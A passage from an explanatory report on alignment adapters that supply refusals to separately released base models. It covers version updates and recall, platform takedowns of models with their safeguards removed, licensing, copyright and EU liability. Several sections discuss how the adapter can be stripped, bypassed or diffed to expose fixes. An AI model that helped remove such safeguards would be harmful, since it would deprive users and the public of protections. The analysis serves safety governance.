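C repeats its 78 combination tests, loads version 2 beside version 1, moves a small share of traffic to version 2, and then moves the rest. Its customers don't need to do anything. C should keep version 1 for a while in case version 2 turns out worse.

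Organisations that keep the adapter in a separate file from the base weights can download an update in about half a minute on a 100-megabit connection, but they have to know it exists. If their loader accepts only one hash, it protects them from a swapped file but also keeps them on version 1. B can solve this by signing each new version and publishing a signed list of withdrawn versions, which the loader checks at every start. A machine without an internet connection cannot fetch that list, and a hospital may reasonably prefer an old assistant to one that will not start.

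For merged copies, the cleanest fix is to go back to A's base, merge version 2, quantize again if necessary and repeat the tests. B can offer a shortcut in the form of a patch:

$$(W + \Delta_1) + (\Delta_2 - \Delta_1) = W + \Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the corrections from the two versions. Their difference has rank at most 32, so B can publish it as a 0.8 GB adapter. This patch suits 16-bit copies with version 1 merged at full strength, and adds a little rounding error. Anyone unsure which version a copy contains can subtract A's base and compare the result with both adapters.

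C's customers would also receive a corrected ordinary model automatically, so the small adapter file mainly helps the 200 organisations in the middle row, which would otherwise have to download 140 GB.

### Why a download can't be recalled

Once someone has the adapter, it runs without contacting B. B can delete the file from its page, which stops new downloads there but does not affect backups, re-uploads or merged copies. A licence may require people to stop using version 1, but B cannot check whether they have.

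Releasing version 2 can make version 1 more dangerous, because anyone with both can subtract one from the other and study what B fixed. B should therefore give version 2 to C and other known hosts before publishing it or describing the fault.

Deletion carries a risk specific to alignment adapters. Some servers download their files again each time they start. If B deletes version 1, any of these servers that fails open will start with A's base alone, so a withdrawal meant to fix one kind of bad answer would remove all the refusals. B should announce a withdrawal date, keep version 1 available to existing hosts until then, and leave the page up afterwards with the old file's hash, a description of the fault and a link to version 2.

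### Takedowns on Hugging Face and Civitai

Platforms can take down files against their publishers' wishes, but they have done so unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having their safeguards removed. This count misses unlabelled models and may include several copies of the same one, so it is only a rough guide to the scale.

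Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it to. In early October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Others with similar marketing stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

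Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everyone is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argued that a model without them merely answers questions and need not serve a harmful purpose. Both points are fair, and a policy based on the maker's purpose can't resolve the issue, because people can use the same file for harmful or harmless purposes.

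*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people without their consent. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, and many were LoRA adapters. Of all the variants, 96% targeted women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) studied 230,000 models and over 40 million images on Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and deepfakes.

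In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban covered every depiction of a real person, however innocent, and Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Moderators then only had to decide whether an adapter depicted a real person, rather than guess how anyone would use it, and they could remove it without affecting the base model or any other adapter.

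The ban didn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. By then, the variants Hawkins counted had almost 15 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. The site's policy prohibited sexual content made without consent, but a model of a real person can also produce harmless pictures, so the policy left the same gap as it does for cyberattacks.

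This kind of moderation can remove files that add something harmful, such as an adapter that teaches A's base to help with cyberattacks. It can't stop someone from running the base without B's adapter, because that person has downloaded only A's legitimate release.

### The records an adapter should carry

B, C and the platforms can do little of this without knowing what a file is and where it came from. The configuration file in Hugging Face's format isn't enough, so B should publish a fuller record with every release.

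| Record | What B should include | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Version, and a hash for each tested format | Rejecting a base that B hasn't tested |
| Adapter | Version, hash, signature, rank and the matrices it changes | Recognising the file and choosing the right scan |
| Training data | Sources, languages, subjects and the share of safety examples | Predicting where the adapter may be weak |
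| Test results | Harmful answers, needless refusals and ability, with the adapter on, off and at partial strength | Checking that a host's copy behaves like B's |
| Known faults | Each fault, the versions it affects and the fix | Deciding how urgently to update |
| Licence | Terms for the adapter and the base licence it relies on | Checking that a host may run the pair |
| Contact | An address that someone monitors, and a mailing list | Reporting faults and hearing about new versions |

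In the example, the training-data summary would have let a host in Lisbon see that B used few Portuguese safety examples and run its own tests for the problem. B should sign the record along with the files. When C merges the adapter, it should copy the record into the new checkpoint and add the strength and number format it used. Otherwise, the next person to receive that checkpoint won't know that it needs version 2.

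## Licensing the adapter and the base

Firm C needs permission from firm A to run the base and from firm B to run the adapter. B chooses the terms for its own file, but A's licence may restrict that choice, and if B breaches it, B may have to delete the file. How far A's licence reaches depends on its wording and on whether copyright law treats an adapter as a version of a base that it doesn't contain, which is unsettled. Developers ran into this problem in 2023, when many had improved a model they weren't free to pass on.

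### The weight differences of 2023

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed these researchers to distribute and adapt the model, but only for non-commercial research. The licence was personal, and nobody could sublicense it without Meta's written consent. A researcher who had improved LLaMA therefore had no clear way to give others the right to use Meta's weights in the improved model.

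On 30 March 2023 the research group LMSYS released Vicuna, a chat assistant trained from LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations. LMSYS published only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and said in the notes for FastChat, its software project, that it did so to comply with Meta's licence. Users obtained LLaMA themselves and ran a script that added the difference to LLaMA's weights. LMSYS warned in its *Vicuna Model Card* that the difference was no use on its own. In April the research team CarperAI released StableVicuna, a further-trained version of Vicuna, in the same way (European Open Source AI Index, *StableVicuna*).

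These differences were as large as the models themselves. At two bytes per number, the file for a 13-billion-parameter model took up 26 GB, while a rank-16 adapter for the same model would have been about 125 MB. Combining the differences with the base weights needed around 60 GB of memory. A few projects, such as Alpaca-LoRA in March 2023, published low-rank adapters for LLaMA, but the developers of the better-known assistants didn't.

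By publishing weight differences, the research groups avoided giving Meta's weights to people Meta hadn't approved. Their work was still subject to Meta's other terms, and both Vicuna and StableVicuna carried non-commercial licences. People without Meta's approval could still use the assistants, because a leaked copy of LLaMA was already circulating widely and the script for applying the differences worked just as well with it.

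LMSYS stopped distributing Vicuna as a weight difference before Meta offered a more permissive licence. Vicuna 1.3, released on 22 June 2023, was a complete set of weights still based on the first LLaMA. Four weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed redistribution and most commercial use. In August, LMSYS released complete weights for a Vicuna built on Llama 2 and listed Meta's new licence as the model's licence. Distributing only the weight difference would then have given users an extra step with no legal benefit.

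### Base licences that reach an adapter

All the common public licences let B publish an adapter, but they attach different duties to it.

Suppose A's base were a Llama model. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) leaves B the owner of its modifications and doesn't prescribe a licence for them. But if B uses Llama, or text that Llama generated, to train or improve an AI model that B then distributes, the model's name must begin with "Llama". This duty depends on how B made the model, so it applies even if an adapter isn't a derivative work. C, whose service contains Llama, must display "Built with Llama" on its website or in its documentation. The licence doesn't define the term "derivative works", which it uses, but Meta calls fine-tuned versions derivative models in its developer FAQ.

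A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released the model needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. C could grow past this limit after the release without needing a new licence. Fortune (2023) pointed out the limit on the day Llama 2 came out.

The Llama 2 licence also banned using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. B could therefore have published an adapter for Llama 2, but couldn't have used Llama 2 to write the example answers for an adapter on A's base. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and relied on the naming duty instead. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, is a marked-up comparison of the two licences.

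A company's location can also affect its rights to the base weights. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. If B were based in Munich, it would have no licence to train an adapter on one of these models, although people there could use C's finished product.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the Gemma models before Gemma 4, cover more of B's own work because they extend to "Model Derivatives". These include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and separate models trained on its outputs to behave like it. An adapter fairly clearly fits the first two descriptions. B would have to include Google's use restrictions in its own licence as an enforceable term, give recipients a copy of Google's terms and mark any files it had changed. If B broke the terms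 and Google ended the agreement, B would have to delete its copies of both the adapter and Gemma.

Google abandoned this approach for its next generation, announcing on 2 April 2026 that Gemma 4 would be the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026). By then people had made over 100,000 variants of the earlier models. Adapters for those models stay under the old terms, so B has to check the version number as well as the name of the base.

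OpenRAIL-M, written by the research project BigScience (2022), lets B choose any licence that passes on a list of prohibited uses. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, a compliance manual from the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, treats LoRA training as a modification of the model. The prohibited uses include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, so if A's base came under OpenRAIL-M, C could hardly sell its medical-records adapter to a hospital whose doctors wanted help reading test results. Under the licence, users should also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which would help B if it used OpenRAIL-M for the adapter and needed people to install version 2.

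Apache 2.0 has much less effect on a separate adapter. Its definition of derivative works, reproduced with commentary in O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0*, excludes works that "remain separable from" the original or merely link to its interfaces. The drafters had software libraries in mind, but a LoRA file that names its base and loads beside it matches the description well. B could then license the adapter on any terms and wouldn't have to include A's notices. Once C merges the adapter, the result contains the base, so C has to pass on the licence, keep A's notices and state that it changed the files.

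The MIT licence is shorter and requires only that people keep its text with any substantial part of the original. Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval* why some model developers are nevertheless moving to OpenMDW, a licence from the Linux Foundation. Software licences may not expressly cover weights, or the other kinds of rights that could apply to them. OpenMDW therefore grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so B wouldn't have to know which of them A holds.

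Some licences begin with MIT wording and add commercial conditions. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence that required very large products to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the licence for its successor, Kimi K3, goes further. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if its whole group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over any 12 months, and the condition also covers derivative works. That averages 1.7 million dollars a month, whereas the duty to display the name starts at 20 million a month. If C sold general access to the pair, it could need Moonshot's permission however generous B's licence was. If it sold only a records tool with the model built in, it would probably not count as selling access to models.

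| Base licence | May B publish an adapter? | Licence for the adapter | Duties for later users | Can the supplier end the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | For non-commercial research | B's own, consistent with Meta's | Non-commercial use only | Yes, at any time |
| Llama 4 | Yes | B's choice, with "Llama" first in the name | Meta's licence and use policy for the base | Yes, for a breach |
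| Gemma before version 4 | Yes | B's choice, including Google's use restrictions | Google's use restrictions | Yes, for a breach |
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes | B's choice, including the prohibited uses | Prohibited uses, and reasonable efforts to stay up to date | The copyright licence is irrevocable |
| Apache 2.0, including Gemma 4 | Yes | B's choice | Notices, if they pass on the base or a merged copy | No, but patent rights end if the user sues over patents |
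| MIT | Yes | B's choice | The licence text, if they pass on the base or a merged copy | No clause for doing so |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Yes | B's choice | The licence text and notices, if they pass on the base or a merged copy | Rights end if the user sues over patents or copyright |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | B's choice | A separate agreement for larger model hosts, and the name on very large products | No clause for doing so |

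The last column also matters to B because of how it affects C. If Meta ended C's licence, Llama 4's terms would require C to delete the base, along with any merged checkpoint, since that contains the base. C could keep a separate adapter but would have no base to run it on.

### Whether an adapter is a derivative work

A has a claim over the adapter under copyright law, as opposed to its licence, only if copyright protects the base weights and the adapter takes enough from them to count as a derivative work.

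A's copyright claim is doubtful from the start. In the United States a work needs a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn protection. Training software, not anyone at A, set the values of the 70 billion weights. A could answer that its staff selected the data, designed the network and made thousands of decisions that shaped the result. But copyright doesn't protect methods, and many of those decisions look more like designing a method than writing something. European law separately protects investment in some databases, but weights don't fit that law well either, since a user can't look up individual items in them. If A loses this argument, the same reasoning would leave B's adapter unprotected too.

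Even if copyright does protect the base, an ordinary LoRA file contains none of it. The two thin matrices start as random numbers and zeros, and in the simplest form of training each step changes $B$ as follows:

$$B_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x$ is the signal entering the base matrix, and $g$ measures how the error would change if the matrix's output changed. Calculating $x$ and $g$ requires running the base, so the base influences every number in the adapter. But the adapter file doesn't contain $W$, and nobody could rebuild a 140 GB model from 0.4 GB of corrections.

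Two kinds of adapter file are exceptions. Some training programs save a complete retrained copy of the embedding table or the output layer beside the thin matrices, often because the developer has added new tokens to mark the turns of a conversation. In a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, each of these tables holds about 1.05 billion numbers (2.1 GB), and most of those numbers may be nearly the same as in the base. B can spot this from the size of the file. The other exception is the adapter for the locked base that Ahn and colleagues designed, which contains the largest components of the original matrices. B would then be distributing A's material and would need A's permission on any view of the law.

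If the adapter contains nothing from the base, the base's owner has to argue that training against the base is enough to make the adapter a derivative work. Two American video game cases give some idea of how a court might respond. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered a device that sat between a game and its console and altered values as the game ran. The court held that it was not a derivative work, because it didn't incorporate the protected game in any concrete or permanent form. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court ruled against a company selling new levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, but they described new scenes in detail and were in effect new stories about the game's hero.

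An adapter resembles the device in the earlier case because it alters a model's calculations at run time and leaves the original untouched. It also resembles the level files because it is a permanent work that runs only with one particular original. But the decision about the levels depended on a story and characters that copyright clearly protects, and a matrix of weights has nothing comparable. A court following these cases would probably find that a separate adapter isn't a derivative work. A would have a much easier case against a merged checkpoint, which reproduces nearly all of the base in altered form.

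Two European judgments from November 2025 concern the reverse situation, in which the owners of training material claimed that a model's weights were copies of it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights didn't store or reproduce them. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that the weights of OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics, which the models had memorised and could return in response to simple prompts. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

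The courts disagreed about what weights contain, but both looked for the protected work inside the model, and neither treated training alone as enough to make the weights a copy. That approach favours B, because A's weights can't be recovered from B's adapter. Neither court decided whether weights themselves are protected.

### Who is bound by copyright and who by contract

A contract can cover things that copyright doesn't, but it binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Google's contractual definition of Model Derivatives, for example, can oblige B to treat its adapter as a derivative even if a court would not consider it one under copyright law.

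Suppose one of B's customers downloads an unofficial copy of A's base from a file-sharing site. If copyright protects the base, A can act against this customer, who has no licence. If it doesn't, A must show that the customer agreed to A's terms. Many model licences state that anyone who uses the model accepts them, but courts are often reluctant to enforce such terms against people who had no clear notice of them. A asks for agreement on its own download page, which this customer bypassed.

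Long chains of agreements can also make it unclear who may enforce a licence. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagined that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a third person online. Mitchell didn't know whether the victim could sue under the licence's ban on harassment, or whether BigScience could sue either the harasser or the company that failed to enforce the ban. Mitchell thought the licence should make this clearer. LLaMA's 2023 licence at least settled whether a victim could sue under it, because it expressly gave no rights to third parties.

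### Missing and mismatched licences on Hugging Face

Published licence labels are a poor guide to a user's rights. Jewitt, Li and colleagues audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the developer dropped the model's restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

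*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Fine-tuned models tended to carry more permissive licences than the models they came from, often in breach of the original terms.

An adapter can sometimes carry a different licence label from its base without breaching the base licence. Meta lets B own its modifications, so B could label an adapter for Llama 4 as Apache 2.0, provided it followed Meta's naming rule and didn't suggest that Apache 2.0 covered the base. The same label on a merged checkpoint would be wrong, because B can't grant Apache rights over Meta's weights. An adapter for an older Gemma model would have to include Google's use restrictions, which Apache 2.0 doesn't contain. C therefore has to check each label against the base licence and the type of file. The check matters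 more as the catalogue grows, since a single restricted base could affect all 12 of C's task adapters.

### Apple's private agreement with Google

A and B could avoid most of these uncertainties by negotiating a private licence. The most prominent recent example is a multi-year agreement that Google and Apple announced on 12 January (Google, 2026). Their joint statement describes the next generation of Apple's models as "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", which sounds like a licence for a base.

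Apple has since described an arrangement less like B's. It calls its five third-generation models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and mentions adapters only for certain image-editing features. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* quotes Apple vice-president Amar Subramanya, who said Apple had refined four of the five using outputs from Gemini models. Gemini's known contribution to those four is therefore text or other material that it generated and Apple's models learned from. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, added that Apple uses none of the models Google supplies to its own customers. The fifth and largest model runs on NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud, and neither account makes clear how much of it came from Gemini.

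Apple and Google haven't published their contract, so its price, limits and termination terms are unknown. Llama 2's public terms would have forbidden Apple to use Llama's outputs to improve its own models, but Google could agree to allow this in a private licence. Because both companies signed the contract, they can know their rights without a court deciding whether the new models are derivative works.

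### Terms for firms A and B

A and B need a contract that works whichever way the courts decide, so it should describe the files directly and not rely on the phrase "derivative work".

| Subject | What A and B should agree |
|---|---|
| Training and publication | B may train on the base and publish adapters for it |
| Ownership | A owns whatever rights exist in the base, and B those in the adapter |
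| Merged copies | C may merge and quantize the pair if it passes on both licences and B's record |
| New base versions | A gives B early access, and notice before it withdraws an old version |
| Faults | Hosts install B's urgent corrections within a fixed number of days |
| Ending the licence | Hosts that haven't broken the terms may keep running the pair while they move their customers |
| Use without the adapter | Nobody offers the base to the public without B's adapter or an approved replacement |
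| Enforcement | B, as well as A, may enforce the rule about use without the adapter |

Apache 2.0 is a familiar licence and would attract more hosts to the adapter, but it would not let B require them to apply corrections. A custom licence could, but every host's lawyers would have to read it. B could reasonably publish the adapter under Apache 2.0 and require updates in separate contracts with commercial hosts like C, which have the most users.

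B's adapter depends on C's right to run the base, so the notice periods matter more to B than to the publisher of an ordinary model. Six months' notice would give B time to retrain the adapter for another version of the base and C time to repeat its 78 combination tests.

### Requiring the adapter to stay attached

Only the base model's licensor can effectively require the adapter, by making it a condition of using the base. The adapter's licence covers only the adapter file, so anyone who discards that file no longer needs permission from the adapter's licensor.

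Licences with similar conditions already exist. LLaMA's 2023 licence prohibited people from removing any protection that Meta used with the model. In April 2025, NVIDIA's Open Model License automatically ended a user's rights if they disabled a safety guardrail. By October, NVIDIA had softened this rule to let users remove a guardrail if they replaced it with a substantially similar one that suited their purpose. The softer rule is a sensible one for A to adopt, because C might replace B's adapter with a better one, and the stricter rule would end C's rights for doing so.

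However, the October wording applied to guardrails "contained in the Model", which might not cover B's adapter. If A's licence defines the model as the base weights alone, the adapter is not contained in it, and a host that leaves the adapter out hasn't removed anything from the model. A should define the licensed product as the base together with an approved adapter, identify both by their hashes, and state that the licence does not permit serving the base alone.

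The base license should also allow some uses of the bare base. B needs to run it to train new versions and to test the pair with the adapter off. Publishers of task adapters may need it for training, and researchers need it to check A's claims about safety. A rule against offering the bare base to the public would allow this work and still cover the dangerous case.

A would lose something commercially by adding a guardrail clause, because C can choose among capable bases that come without one. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April has no such clause, and it borrows Apache's exclusion of separable works. NVIDIA has since moved further, using OpenMDW-1.1 for its largest Nemotron model and the whole Nemotron 3.5 series, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0. A also can't add the clause to a version it has already released under an irrevocable licence,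 so it would have to wait for its next base.

When C runs a public service, A can check compliance by sending the service a few harmful test requests from an ordinary customer account. If A's base behaved like the Llama 2 base that Qi and colleagues tested, ten requests would produce about seven harmful answers without the adapter and hardly any with it. A content filter could hide the difference, so A should also compare some harmless answers with B's reference set. A could get stronger evidence if the contract required C to keep signed logs of the files it loads, or to run the base and adapter in trusted hardware.

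The contract should also specify what happens after a failed check. Ordinary damages for breach of contract depend on proving a loss, and A would struggle to prove how much money it had lost when C ran a model without refusals. A right to suspend the licence within hours would be more useful, with a short period for C to correct an honest mistake. If copyright protects the base, C would infringe it by continuing to use the base after suspension. If it doesn't, A would have to ask a court to enforce the contract, so the contract should let A seek an urgent order.

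A has far fewer options when anyone can download the base. It can test services that advertise its model, complain to a platform that distributes a version without the adapter, and write to companies that have assets worth suing for. It can't know what people run on their own machines, and breaching a licence won't deter someone who intends to commit fraud with the base. The condition is still worth including as a rule for commercial hosts, but A should judge the safety of the release as if the condition weren't there.

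## Working out who is responsible

The contract between firms A, B and C can divide a loss among them, but it doesn't bind a regulator or a patient harmed after a bad answer. Their rights depend on public law, which legislators mostly wrote with a single developer in mind. When one firm supplies the base weights and another supplies the alignment adapter, that law puts most of the duties on A and C and very few on B.

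### The one-third rule in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from systems built on it, such as C's chat service. The firm that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider". The Act doesn't settle when someone who modifies another firm's model also becomes a provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for this. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

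Enforcement against model providers has begun. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a modification that used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For ordinary large language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations as

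$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Suppose A trained its base on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, and B trained its adapter on 1 billion:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{base}} &= 6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 15\text{ trillion} = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \\
C_{\text{adapter}} &= 6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 1\text{ billion} = 4.2 \times 10^{20} \\
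\frac{C_{\text{adapter}}}{C_{\text{base}}} &\approx 0.007\%
\end{aligned}$$

B would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many, to reach a third. The 0.007% figure is a little too high because LoRA training skips calculating changes to the frozen base weights, which is about a third of the work.

If A kept its training compute secret and B couldn't estimate it, the threshold for a base like A's would drop to a fallback of one third of $10^{23}$ operations. The Commission normally starts treating a text model as general-purpose at $10^{23}$. B would need about 79 billion tokens to reach the fallback threshold, still far more than it used.

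A developer that does much heavier post-training on someone else's base model should count more carefully, because Olmo 3's post-training took about a fifth as long as its base training.

If A hires B to make the adapter, this arithmetic doesn't matter, because the Commission treats later development on the provider's behalf as part of the same model. A would be responsible for documenting B's work as well as its own.

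### Whether the threshold leaves a gap

B supplies 0.007% of the compute but nearly all the refusals, so compute is a poor measure of how much B changes the model's behavior. It would be just as poor at detecting an adapter trained to remove refusals, which takes even less compute.

The European Commission defends the rule by arguing that EU product law already treats an altered product as new only after important changes, and that most fine-tuning doesn't change a model that much. It also argues that a modification that passes the threshold has probably used a great deal of data, which makes it worthwhile to require a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. Because the threshold is relative, it treats firms that modify small and large models alike. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking,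 and says that it may change its approach. Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

For a base of A's size, this defence is fairly convincing, because making B a provider would not have made anyone safer. The Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. B would have had to document its training, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its data, but none of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. If B had released the adapter free of charge under an open-source licence, most of the documentation duties would not have applied.

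The gap is more serious for larger models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. If A had used twice as much compute, it would have had these duties, but B would still have had none of them, even though its adapter might be the main protection against misuse.

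In that case, under the Commission's reasoning, A is responsible for what happens to the adapter. Duties move to the modifier at the one-third mark partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect systemic risk. This implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and running the base without its adapter is the easiest to foresee. A also couldn't use B's refusals to argue that its base has no systemic risk, because the Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class.

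B might also bear some responsibility. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the change is significant, so the Commission could in principle treat even a very small adapter as a significant change. Nothing in its FAQ suggests that it intends to.

### What A and C must still do

As the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, A must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the base the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If A is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. An open release can exempt A from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, only if people can use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A licence does not qualify if it sets special terms for products above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. Charging C for the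 base would also end the exemption.

The clause that forbids serving the base without B's adapter is a borderline case. The guidelines allow specific safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk, so A could more easily justify a ban on offering the bare base to the public than a ban on running it at all.

Once C puts the pair into a service, C is the provider of an AI system. It must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and mark generated text in a form that software can detect. High-risk uses carry heavier duties. Suppose a hospital wants C's medical-records adapter to help decide which emergency patients to see first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but merely finding old test results may not be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027.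 The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

From then on, responsibility for triage depends on who chose that use. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the rules fit together:

- If C sells the pair for triage, C is the provider of a high-risk system and has to manage its risks, document it and assess it before release.
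- If the hospital takes C's general assistant and uses it for triage on its own initiative, the hospital becomes the provider. C must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing, unless it has clearly said that its system is not for high-risk use.
- If C sells a triage system and the hospital merely uses it, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must suspend the system and report the problem if it has reason to think that the system is dangerous.

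A high-risk provider also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies its models and components, covering the information and technical access it requires. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty or the duty to cooperate. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so A needs an agreement with C even if A publishes the base openly. B might qualify for the exemption if it ships a separate adapter, which looks like a component, but not if it ships a merged checkpoint, which is a general-purpose model.

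If the hospital's own technicians switched B's adapter off, that would probably count as a "substantial modification" and make the hospital the provider. The exact boundary isn't settled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) noted that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibility along the supply chain.

One of the July amendments comes close to dealing with removable alignment directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited supplying systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Under the recitals, refusal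 training is one possible safeguard, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. Leaving out an adapter is hardly a significant technical modification, so a supplier whose only protection against this material was a separate file would have a weak defence. Legislators could extend the same test to other kinds of harm.

### Who pays under the new product liability rules

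The AI Act lets regulators fine a firm, but an injured person who wants compensation has to rely on other law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products without proving carelessness. They still have to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume some of this when a product is too complex for the claimant to explain or when the defendant withholds evidence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so C's business customers can't use it to recover lost profits.

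Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it online. A "component" can be intangible, and a base model and an adapter both seem to qualify. If C's service is defective, C is liable as its manufacturer. A or B is also liable if its own component was defective and made the service defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable firm, and the firms can then dispute their shares.

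A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider any failure to do so. This matters for B if its adapter only makes the model refuse dangerous requests, because an adapter that lets them through does not serve its only purpose.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive when its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If B were a university group that gave the adapter away, a patient couldn't claim against B under these rules. C would still be liable for a fault in the adapter because C built it into a commercial service. An open licence alone doesn't give B this protection. If B is a company that publishes the adapter to win consulting work, a court could well find that it acted commercially. The IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive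 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial activity.

Now suppose that somebody is hurt after the adapter has gone missing.

If C's server loses the adapter file and starts answering from the bare base, C pays, because its customers were entitled to expect an assistant with refusals and C controlled the server. C could try to recover some of the money from B by showing that B's loader kept running without the adapter and gave no warning. B would reply that its adapter can't have caused harm while it wasn't running. A would say that its base behaved as documented, which is a good defence if true.

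If another company, D, strips out the adapter and sells access to the base, D should be liable, because someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market takes the manufacturer's place. But where no product-safety rule defines which changes are substantial, the test under the directive is whether the original manufacturer foresaw the change in its risk assessment. B has tested its pair with the adapter off, as it should, and D could cite those tests as proof that B foresaw the removal. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since testing the danger of removing the adapter doesn't mean approving its removal. B should still state in its records that removal is outside the intended use. If D downloaded only A's base, it has modified nothing, and an injured person would have to sue D as the maker of a new service that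 contains A's base.

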